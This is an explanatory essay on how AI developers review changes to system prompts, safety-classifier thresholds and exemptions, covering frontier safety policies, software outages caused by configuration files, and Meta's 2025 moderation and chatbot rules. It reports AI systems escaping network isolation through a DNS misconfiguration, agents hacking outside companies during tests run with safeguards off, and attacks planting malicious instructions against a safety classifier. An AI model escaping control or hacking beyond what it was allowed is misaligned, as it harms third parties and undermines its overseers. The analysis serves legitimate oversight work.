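Anthropic found the harmful sentences by ablation, the method xAI had used on Grok's prompt in July. To ablate a 40-line prompt line by line, engineers run the full prompt and 40 copies, each missing a different line, on the same tasks. If the score rises when a line is missing, that line was probably doing harm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) stresses that everything else must stay fixed, and lists the model, the set of tasks, the token budget and the scoring among the things that can spoil the comparison. Anthropic's result holds up fairly well on this point, because the drop on Opus 4.6 rules out the new model as the explanation.

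Small drops are hard to detect. Suppose a model solves 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. If a team tries each prompt on a separate set of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so the test can't reliably detect a real 3-point drop. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 3,750 tasks per prompt. If the team instead gives both prompts the same tasks and compares the results pair by pair, fewer than 900 tasks are enough, provided only one task in ten comes out differently. A team that runs dozens of evaluations will see a drop in one of them by chance, even if the prompt change did no harm, and Anthropic reported neither the number of evaluations nor the number of tasks. It was probably still right to remove the limits, because two models had shown the same drop and removing the limits had little downside.

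Prompt lines also interact, so their effects don't simply add up. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested this on a security detection task with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, varying the system prompt and the user's prompt separately. The figures are the share of real threats the model caught.

| | Neutral user prompt | Security-minded user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% |
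| Security-minded system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% |

The security-minded user prompt raised detection by almost 15 points with a neutral system prompt, but lowered it by almost 13 with a security-minded one. An engineer who tested removing it in only one of these settings would draw the wrong conclusion about the other. The 100% ceiling on detection could explain a smaller gain, but not a loss. Testing every combination of 40 lines would take about a trillion versions, so teams have to choose which combinations matter. Anthropic's word limits caused problems "in combination with other prompt changes", so lines that are still in the prompt may have contributed.

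Finally, a line can matter because of its length alone. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested the notes from past work that a coding agent receives as memory, which sometimes contain stray instructions. Deleting the lines with instructions increased the number of successful runs out of four by 0.60, while deleting the same number of other lines at random increased it by 0.48. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from shortening the text. A careful ablation controls for length, as *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) does by replacing instructions with meaningless symbols of exactly the same length in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

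### Tests as a second reviewer

A reviewer usually sees a diff, which shows the lines a change removes and adds. Nobody could have predicted a 3% drop on one evaluation from reading Anthropic's two sentences, and Willison picked the wrong sentence in OpenAI's diff. Reviewers may also focus on the wrong lines. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined 17 models and found that instructions about persona or format changed their internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely did. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the biggest commercial ones. But Anthropic's word limits were a format instruction, which a busy reviewer is likely to approve with little scrutiny.

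Tests can therefore cover the part of a second review that a person can't. But they only catch problems they are designed to detect, and a clean result can mislead a human approver into thinking that someone has checked the whole change. If the author of a change also picks the tests, the author is in effect choosing the reviewer, which removes much of the separation of duties. It is better for someone else to own a fixed set of tests that runs on every change, whether or not the author thinks it is relevant.

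Anthropic's new controls on prompt edits partly address this. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the ablations. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and its engineers are to apply edits meant for one model only to that model. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get more evaluations, a gradual rollout and a soak period, in which the change runs for a while before Anthropic relies on it. More of its staff will use the same version as customers.

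In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked two members of the team that July how review now worked. The system prompt has a code owner, a named person who must approve any change to it. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the test set for its automated reviewer. The team is also building tests for behaviour that annoys users, such as telling them to go to sleep or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Cat Wu said they did not have complete confidence that a prompt edit improved the product, and that coverage was not 100%. Approvers should keep this in mind when they see that all tests passed.

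OpenAI's human testers noticed something that none of its metrics showed, and they did so by using the model rather than reading a description of the change. Both companies also learned of their problems largely from users. An approver who spends half an hour using the changed system will often learn more than one who spends it reading the diff.

### What carries over to safety settings

Claude Code's problems were failures of quality, and the GPT-4o update was only partly a safety failure. But a safety instruction in a system prompt, like a word limit, has effects that are hard to predict from its text, can interact with other lines, and needs to be tested separately on each model. Neumann and colleagues want tests after each update to cover both unsafe answers and needless refusals, because an edit can cause either.

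The warning signals carry over much less well. A programmer will complain when a coding agent becomes forgetful, but a customer who needed a crisis line probably won't report that the hypothetical pharmacy's chatbot stopped offering one. A team that relies on complaints or ratings during a gradual rollout would therefore tend to approve a loosened filter, unless someone also samples the conversations the filter let through.

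Average scores can also hide the rare events that safety settings exist to prevent. In July 2026 Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its most advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old rules were there to prevent the worst outcomes, such as deleted files. If one such rule prevents one disastrous deletion in every 10,000 tasks, a team that removes it and runs 3,000 tasks has only about a 26% chance of seeing a deletion, and would probably dismiss it as a fluke. An ablation scored on coding would show no benefit from the rule. Anthropic argues that newer models have better judgement and no longer need such rules. That may well be right, but the coding scores are weak evidence for it.

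Claude Code does have a separate protection in its auto mode, where a classifier judges actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. Wu told Willison that Anthropic had hired outside testers to attack it with planted malicious instructions. This is a better way to test safety settings than a coding benchmark, because attackers look for cases that a fixed set of tests leaves out.

Classifier thresholds are easier to review than prompts in one way. A team with a good sample of labelled requests and their scores can calculate what a new threshold would have blocked and missed on that sample, without guessing how a model will react. It is hard to get enough harmful examples and label them correctly.

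Soak periods suit changes that loosen a safety setting, because the delay only causes some extra false refusals. A change that tightens a setting in response to live harm should go out quickly, as OpenAI's Sunday-night edit did, and the full set of tests can run afterward.

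## Why a configuration change can skip the review a new model gets

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for assessing their models' most dangerous abilities. In all three, the process is roughly the same: the developer tests a new model, for example on whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a model that reaches a set level needs stronger safeguards. Editing a prompt or a threshold doesn't make the model more capable, so it rarely starts this process, even when the edit weakens a safeguard that the process required.

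*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual order of assessment. Developers first assess what a model can do, then assess whether its safeguards are good enough only if it crosses a capability threshold. If someone later loosens a filter without changing the model, nothing triggers a new round of assessment. The report covers classifiers and access tiers in some detail but leaves out risk governance and organisational security, so it gives no guidance on who may change a classifier once it is running.

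The wider industry has the same gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine elements that the policies tend to share. Eleven of the twelve policies cover model weight security, and nine policies cover when and how often to evaluate a model. The list doesn't include control over changes to safeguards already in use.

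### What starts an assessment

These policies mostly concern catastrophes, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. They don't cover the hypothetical pharmacy's self-harm threshold, Grok's instructions about Musk or GPT-4o's flattery. A fairer test of them is a setting that guards against one of the listed harms, such as the threshold of a classifier that blocks questions about weapons.

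Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days if it discovers that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Loosening a safety threshold meets neither condition, so it does not trigger a separate analysis.

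The policy constrains settings indirectly. Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first version it deployed, and raising a threshold far enough would break that promise. However, the policy doesn't require a second person to check an edit against that promise. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next Risk Report. Each report describes the safeguards as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone changed a threshold the day after that date, outsiders might not learn of it for about seven months.

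Anthropic also commits to making a strong effort to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. It doesn't apply this standard to temporary changes, although it must report the noteworthy ones. The policy requires more people to sign off on an amendment to its text than on a change to a safeguard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, propose any amendment, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say in choosing the board.

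Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment before a new frontier model is first deployed externally. For later versions, the company repeats the assessment only if the model is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for accepting its risks. It looks for such gains at the end of a post-training run, and editing a threshold doesn't involve one.

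Google DeepMind comes closer to covering settings in its rules for the period after release. A model that has reached one of the company's critical capability levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Any material update to a safety case goes to an internal governance body for review, and the assessment behind it may consider how likely someone is to deactivate the safeguards. If an engineer switched off a classifier that the safety case relied on, the case would need an update and the update would need a review. But somebody has to notice that the argument no longer holds and decide that the change is material, and the person best placed to notice is often the one who made the change.

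The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main levels. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The company's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September 2026 Astra became the first model the company judged to have reached Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

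OpenAI's trigger is the widest of the three. It covers new models, unexpectedly capable updates, and significant changes in the conditions under which OpenAI deploys an existing model, if those changes mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are large changes, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model. Switching off Astra's cyber classifiers for every user would surely count, but moving one of their thresholds from 0.5 to 0.6 probably wouldn't. Ten such moves by ten people might have the same effect as switching the classifiers off, without any one of them counting as significant.

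The framework also allows OpenAI to reopen an assessment when new data appears, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company planned automated tests to keep up with models it updates without full retraining. Those tests are meant for changes to the model itself. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a new version of the framework and tighter controls on sandboxing, network access and permissions in its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

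Some laws use computing power to decide which models they cover, but none of the three developers relies on it to trigger an assessment. Such a trigger would do little to catch changes to settings anyway, because editing a prompt uses almost no computing power.

### Reviews at the boundaries between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This separates duties, because the team that wants to move the model on can't do so alone. But the reviews happen between stages, and a released model stays in the last stage for months or years while people keep editing its prompts and filters.

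Settings also matter within each stage. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, staff can connect an internally deployed model to the wider internet and to the company's Slack, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, protections around the model and real-time monitoring. An error in configuring those protections can undo the rest. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address book, to get past its network isolation and gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

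That month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before *continuing* any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is a better model for settings than a single review before launch, because permission can run out. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on the framework. It proposed this for training, and a similar rule for a deployed filter would have to specify which edits end the permission.

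### Two people for the weights

Developers protect model weights much more strictly than most settings. When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it announced that access to model weights would require authorisation from two parties. The announcement also mentioned stronger change management, which may well cover some safety settings, but it explicitly tied two-party control to the weights. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for models that substantially speed up AI research, and the possible measures at that level include controls to prevent unilateral access.

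There is a good reason for the difference. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filter indefinitely, and the developer can't get the weights back. A developer can correct a bad threshold in minutes, but that may not undo its effects, for example if the loosened filter gave someone working instructions for a weapon.

Part of the reasoning for protecting weights also applies to settings. Google DeepMind guards against unauthorised modification of the weights because it could remove safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model". A classifier is a safeguard deployed with the model, and an engineer with the right account can remove it without touching the weights. For an attacker who only wanted a few dangerous answers, that would be much easier than stealing several hundred gigabytes of weights.

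Classifier exemptions also remove a safeguard, and do so openly. Some biologists and security researchers have legitimate reasons to ask questions that a filter would block, so a developer vets them and switches the filter off for their accounts. Anthropic lists exemptions for trusted users, along with the classifiers, among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Exemptions are sensible, because without them the developer would have to loosen the filter for everybody or turn away people working on vaccines. For the exempted user, however, the change has nearly the same effect as releasing a less protected model. It needs no new assessment, and the policy doesn't specify who grants an exemption, how many people must agree or when it expires.

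Google DeepMind's rules let it skip the capability assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as a release to a few trusted testers, but only if its governance body judges the remaining risk acceptable. A developer could apply the same rule to customer exemptions, with one person vetting the customer and another granting access.

Developers also switch off safeguards for their own tests. To some extent they have to, because a test of what a model can do is of little use if a filter blocks the answers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during an internal test in which the company had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards. Gioino (2026) reported this in *We can't trust them completely*, along with Anthropic's admission that Claude models ran without the monitoring and classifiers of the public versions when they hacked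 three companies during testing.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that running with cyber safeguards off was "potentially a factor" in some of the recent incidents, though he didn't tie this to a specific case. Filters on answers might not have stopped an agent that was already loose on a network. He argued more convincingly that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use their models. A published safety assessment covers a particular combination of weights and settings, so readers can learn much less from it about the same weights with different settings.

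Saving computing power is another reason to change settings. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A team short of computing power will be tempted to monitor a smaller share of the traffic.

### Outages that began with a setting or a data file

Software companies have had the same gap for longer, and it has caused some very large outages. They usually release new code gradually, starting with a small group of machines, but often send settings and data files to every machine at once. The details below come from the companies' own incident reports.

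| Incident | What changed | Usual route for code | Route this change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Detection rules in a data file | Staged tests, and customers could stay a version or two behind | All customers' online Windows machines at once |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields | Region by region | Worldwide within seconds |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | The data file of a bot-detection model | Gradual release with health checks | Whole network, refreshed every five minutes |
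| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | A switch that disabled an internal testing tool | Gradual release with health checks | All servers within seconds |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. It put new versions of the program through several stages of testing, but sent files describing new attack techniques straight to customers after an automated check. A file sent on 19 July 2024 contained a rule that used 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. The automated checker also expected 21, so it passed the file. The program tried to read the missing value and crashed Windows. Earlier files had not exposed the mismatch because their rules accepted anything in the last field.

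CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices had crashed, and staff had to repair many by hand. Afterwards, CrowdStrike began sending such files out in stages and let customers control when they received them. It also corrected the checker and had two outside firms review its code. A second check had already existed, but it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the system it was checking. A human approver would probably have made no difference, but installing the file on one Windows machine would have revealed the problem at once.

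On 29 May 2025, Google Cloud engineers added new quota checks to the system that decides whether to allow each customer request. They released the code region by region and nothing went wrong, but the release hadn't tested the checks, which ran only when a particular kind of policy existed. On 12 June someone inserted such a policy, with blank fields that the code couldn't handle. Google's database copied the policy around the world within seconds, and the system crashed everywhere.

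Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished deploying an off switch within forty, although the largest affected region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The company then promised to roll out globally copied data in increments, however urgent the business need, and to put new code in critical systems behind a feature flag that is off by default. It also promised to make this system "fail open", so that requests go through when the check breaks.

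Failing open suits a quota check, where the worst result is that a customer gets more service than they paid for. If a filter on questions about weapons failed open, attackers would have a reason to crash it. A developer who copies these remedies for a safety classifier should usually make it fail closed, the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, even though some outages will then block harmless users.

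The case closest to an AI safety setting happened at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its machine-learning models scores how likely a request is to come from a bot, using features of the request listed in a data file. On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers made a reasonable security improvement to a database's permissions, which caused the query that builds the file to return duplicate rows. The software that reads the file had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The longer file exceeded that limit, so the software crashed and took many websites down for about three hours.

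Only part of the database had the new permissions, so the system produced a good file on some cycles and a bad one on others. The network kept recovering and failing, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those who blocked likely bots also blocked real visitors, even though they hadn't changed their thresholds.

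Nobody could have reviewed this file by hand, because the system generated a new one every five minutes. Someone reviewing the permissions change would have needed to know that a query elsewhere in the system depended on it. Cloudflare's remedy was to check its own generated files as strictly as it checks customer input, and to add more switches to turn off faulty features quickly.

On 5 December such a switch caused the next outage. Cloudflare was gradually rolling out protection for its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular web framework. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new setting, so engineers disabled the tool through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and it triggered a bug that had been there for years. For about 25 minutes, customers accounting for 28 per cent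 of Cloudflare's web traffic got errors. Later that month the company said it would release configuration changes in stages with health checks, as it already did with software.

Crashes like these are easy to notice, and a gradual release would have caught all four when the first few machines failed. A loosened safety filter doesn't cause crashes, so a gradual release will catch it only if someone checks a sample of what the filter lets through.

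### Why the light route survives

The most obvious cause is that settings are meant to be changed quickly. Companies move detection rules and thresholds out of the program so that they can respond to a new attack in minutes, which a full release process would prevent. CrowdStrike's customers were paying for protection against techniques that hackers had started to use that week.

The changes also look small. A reviewer expects a new model to behave differently, but sees one changed number or line and reasonably assumes that little can go wrong. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour et al., 2025) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 software projects on GitHub. Commit messages, the notes in which developers describe their changes, mentioned only 21.9 per cent of them. Developers made most of the prompt changes while working on new features, so these changes were probably part of larger pieces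 of work.

Someone may still have reviewed the other 986 changes, since a colleague can read an edit that its author didn't mention. Public projects may also be more casual than a large company. But a reviewer who doesn't know that a prompt has changed is unlikely to test for it, and an investigator looking in the history for the cause of odd behaviour will get little help from the commit messages. The study also found edits that introduced contradictions into a prompt, and edits that the model's answers didn't follow.

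Ownership of the configuration is also split among teams. A new model usually has a launch team, and under the frameworks a named officer or committee signs it off. But a product team may own the prompt, a safety team the classifier and an infrastructure team the flags, while a sales or partnerships team may ask for exemptions. Each team can make a reasonable decision without seeing what the others have decided. Customers also control some settings when they can choose their own filter levels, as on Azure.

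Finally, there is no agreed test for a changed setting. Developers have spent years building evaluations for dangerous capabilities, with levels that trigger a response, but a team moving a threshold usually has to invent its own test and pass mark. Developers could start with the tests they run on their safeguards before launch and repeat a smaller version after each change.

Not every threshold change should go through the process for a new model. Suppose the pharmacy's requests all arrive in one week and its team finds that 0.8 is too loose. Waiting a week for a committee to restore 0.5 would let through 300 more harmful requests. People also find ways around slow rules, so a committee could end up reviewing fewer changes than one colleague doing quick checks.

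Stopping a model should be even faster and should not require a meeting first. According to IT之家, OpenAI can now halt further model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order. Cloudflare's December outage showed that even a protective change can do damage, but running it on a small share of servers for a few minutes would have revealed the fault.

Developers could close much of the gap without slowing ordinary edits. Every safety case depends on particular settings, and the developer could list each one with the range its tests covered. If the tests covered a weapons classifier at thresholds from 0.3 to 0.5, an engineer could change the threshold within that range with a colleague's approval, but a change to 0.6 would reopen the assessment. The limit should apply to the total change from the tested value, so that ten small changes count the same as one large one. Exemptions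 could have an expiry date and a cap on the number of accounts. Limits would work less well for prompts, which have no range, so the developer would have to rely on rerunning the tests.

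## Meta's 2025 changes to moderation thresholds and chatbot content rules

Two sets of safety rules at Meta drew heavy criticism in 2025, although senior people had approved both. In January, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would loosen the filters that remove posts. In August, Reuters reported on a rulebook for Meta's chatbots that three departments had approved.

### January: filters that need more confidence

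On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg complained in a video of "too many mistakes and too much censorship", according to Tech Policy Press. He promised to tune Meta's filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). This means raising the threshold, which spares some harmless posts but leaves up some harmful ones, as when the hypothetical pharmacy moved from 0.5 to 0.8. Zuckerberg gave no figures for the old or new thresholds.

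Two other changes announced that day had the same effect:

- The filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. If nobody reports a post, this amounts to switching the filter off.
- Meta removed some of its restrictions on what people may post about topics such as immigration and gender. If a post is within the rules, no classifier score makes it a violation.

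Relying on reports works when somebody who objects sees the post. An abusive post in a group whose members all agree with it may never be reported.

Meta made the change because it believed that 10–20% of its millions of daily removals were mistakes, according to FIRE, an American free-speech group that called the new rules promising. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed the mistakes on scanning for every kind of violation. EFF, a digital-rights group, also welcomed Meta's recognition of the problem, and pointed to reports that week that the mistakes included heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content. It hoped Meta would apply the lighter rules to everyone, not just to contentious topics in American politics.

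Meta has said much less about how it made the decision. The changes came just before Donald Trump's second term began, and Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* treated them as an attempt to please him. Meta may have wanted to please him and also been sincere in its complaint about wrongful removals.

### What the Oversight Board could do about it

The Oversight Board is a panel of 21 people from outside Meta who judge users' appeals against its moderation. In late April 2025 it published its first decisions since the changes. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure". Meta had also not said publicly what human rights due diligence it had done, if any, so outsiders could not judge it. Such due diligence means checking in advance whom a decision might harm, and Meta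 has publicly committed to UN principles that call for it.

About 95% of the people who use Meta's services live outside the United States, so the Oversight Board asked Meta to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects around the world, especially in countries at war or in crisis. It also asked Meta to assess the new hate speech rules and report its progress every six months. These requests were among 17 recommendations, which the Board issued more than three months after the changes. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove a particular post, but Meta may decline its policy recommendations.

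The Board isn't fully independent either. It operates separately from Meta, but Meta funds it, as Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* noted. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argued that the April decisions showed the Board itself becoming more permissive towards harmful or discriminatory speech. This may be an honest change of view on hard cases, since the Board published long minority opinions with several of the decisions. But an outside reviewer funded by the company will always be suspected of adapting to the company's direction.

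### What happened to errors and harmful posts

Meta removed far less in the first quarter of 2025 than a year before. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* gives these figures for Facebook and Instagram together:

| Type of content | January to March 2024 | January to March 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 3.4 million | −54% |
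| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | 5.1 million | −35% |
| Spam | 436 million | 366 million | −16% |

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that over the same period it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content stayed low and "largely unchanged for most problem areas". Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to posts that break the rules, from samples. By these measures, the change looks like a success.

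However, the fall in removals is too large for fewer mistakes to explain all of it. If 20% of the 7.4 million hateful conduct removals in early 2024 were wrong, the top of Meta's range, Meta made about 1.5 million mistakes. Removals fell by 4 million, so even if Meta had stopped making mistakes, about 2.5 million of the missing removals would have been correct under the old rules. The estimate is rough, because Meta's range covers all kinds of content and its error rate for hate speech may have been higher.

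Prevalence could stay level anyway, perhaps because few people saw those posts. Another likely reason is that Meta counts violations of its current rules, so when it permits a kind of insult it used to ban, posts containing that insult drop out of the count even though just as many people see them. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert on platforms, made a broader criticism in a New Mexico court case against Meta, testifying that these enforcement reports measure how well Meta detects violations and not how much harm occurs, according to PPC Land. His criticism seems a little unfair when applied to the prevalence figures, which come from samples of what people viewed, but Meta still decides what counts as a violation.

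By the third quarter, Meta was reporting that weekly enforcement mistakes had fallen 90% since January, according to the Particle.news summary *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. Meta also published its precision, the share of removals that were correct, for the first time. Precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so roughly one removal in ten was still wrong. This amounted to at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in one quarter. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose.

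These numbers are hard to reconcile. If Meta once got 10–20% of its removals wrong, then made a tenth as many mistakes and still got one removal in ten wrong, its total removals must have fallen by 80 to 90%. They had not fallen nearly that much by the first quarter, so Meta probably counts "mistakes" more narrowly in the first figure than in the second. The precision figures are more useful, and Meta deserves credit for publishing them. But precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts the filters missed, and raising the threshold mainly increases that number.

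### The chatbot rulebook

The second set of rules, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, covered what Meta's own chatbots may write. The document ran to more than 200 pages and defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable, though not necessarily ideal, when they built and trained the company's AI products. Jeff Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained it, told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that Meta used it to train the model and that it wasn't a loose discussion of what the guidelines should be.

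These rules let a chatbot "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters report carried in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules marked as acceptable a sample reply that admired the body of a child who had given their age as eight, but they forbade describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. They also let a chatbot write an argument that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

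According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. After Reuters sent questions in August 2025, Meta removed the passages allowing flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta had not revised the other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version.

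Deleting the passages was quick, but it didn't retrain any model that had learned from them. Within weeks Meta made what a spokeswoman called "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025). It blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with teenagers and limited teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity.

### Several signatures and one employer

Meta says its senior policy staff never meant to authorise the passages. If so, they signed a long document without noticing some of its worst sentences. Otherwise, they noticed the sentences and accepted them. A company can fix the first problem by splitting up the document and requiring someone to read each entry on children. If staff knowingly accepted the passages, the company needs an approver with different loyalties.

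Stone's defence also makes the approval look worse, because if Meta's policies already banned sexualised role play between adults and minors, any reviewer who compared the rulebook with those policies could have found the conflict.

Companies ask for several signatures because lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist bring different knowledge. But these people shared an employer, a product to launch and presumably a deadline. Reviewers who share assumptions tend to miss the same things, so each extra signature adds less than the one before. A reviewer's independence depends on whether they can refuse without being penalized and whether they gain from the launch.

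Court filings from January 2026 suggest that refusing to approve the chatbot rules might have meant opposing Zuckerberg. DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster that carried the Reuters report, quotes the summary of a February 2024 meeting at which he wanted the rules to be "less restrictive than proposed" and wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations. In messages the next month, two employees wrote that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta answered that the same documents show him directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. The filings don't link him to the passages on children, but they suggest that he had overruled some staff who proposed tighter rules, and later approvers would probably have known that.

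### What followed, up to late 2026

Fortune (2025) reported in October that parents would be able to block particular AI characters and see what their teenagers discussed with them, but not the full chats. In January 2026, days before a trial in New Mexico (The American Bazaar, 2026), Meta paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready.

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, before the rulebook became public, mainly over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered Meta to bar under-18s in the state from romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. He also observed that Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its safety tools, then "expressed exasperated surprise"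 that users were not using the chatbots as intended. The order covers only New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

Later that month Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion to end a separate case, without admitting wrongdoing. It reached this settlement with 52 attorneys general, most of whom represent US states. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino (2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*) that the deal lacks his state's ban on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. But the deal adds an independent auditor that will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can take concerns directly to the states (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

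| Reviewer | Connection to Meta | When the reviewer acts | Power over Meta's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who approved the chatbot rules | Employees | Before the rules apply | Can withhold approval |
| Oversight Board | Funded by Meta | Afterwards, mostly on appeals | Recommendations |
| Settlement auditor | Meta and the states choose it jointly | Afterwards | Can require a plan to correct a material weakness; other advice is non-binding |
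| New Mexico court | None | Afterwards, if someone sues | Binding orders |

Only the employees see a rule before it takes effect. The auditor is the closest thing to an independent check inside the company, but its remit covers only the settlement's terms, so it will not approve new chatbot rules. The states must keep its reports confidential. Meta can omit anything it considers proprietary from the public summary, and the requirement may end after five years, according to Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*.

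### The case for leaving the decision to management

Many people would reply that setting policy is management's job. How much offensive speech to tolerate to avoid suppressing harmless posts is a value judgement that experts can't settle by measurement. Executives answer for these decisions to shareholders, advertisers and courts. An outside body with a veto would set speech rules for billions of people while answering to hardly any of them.

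Judge Biedscheid made a similar point when he refused New Mexico's request for a child safety monitor. He had compared Meta's platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. In his view, the state wanted a monitor who would measure the pollution and also choose what to test for, set the acceptable levels and make the owner manufacture a different product.

Outside control can also bring political pressure. EFF (2026) warned that the August settlement seems to let the attorneys general enforce some of Meta's content restrictions, and elected officials have their own views about what people should read. Outside control can slow decisions as well. The Oversight Board found that Meta was too slow to start its crisis measures during the British riots of summer 2024, when three posts calling for violence stayed up. Meta would have been slower still if it had needed an outsider's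 permission.

These arguments against giving outsiders control over every rule apply well to the January change. Its defenders had evidence of wrongful removals, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh those removals. But management could have kept the decision and still shown the evidence to someone outside the company first. It could have run the new thresholds on a sample of recent posts, had people label what the filters would now miss, and given the Board the results in confidence. Since the change loosened a filter, a few weeks' delay would mostly have meant more wrongful removals like those Meta had been making for years.

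The arguments are much weaker for the chatbot rules. Nobody, including Meta, defended the passages on children once they were public. A company could give an outside child-protection specialist a veto over only the entries on minors, with little effect on the rest of the product. Reuters in effect did that specialist's job when it asked Meta about the passages, and Meta deleted them within weeks.

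## Misuse of Twitter's internal account tools, 2017 to 2020

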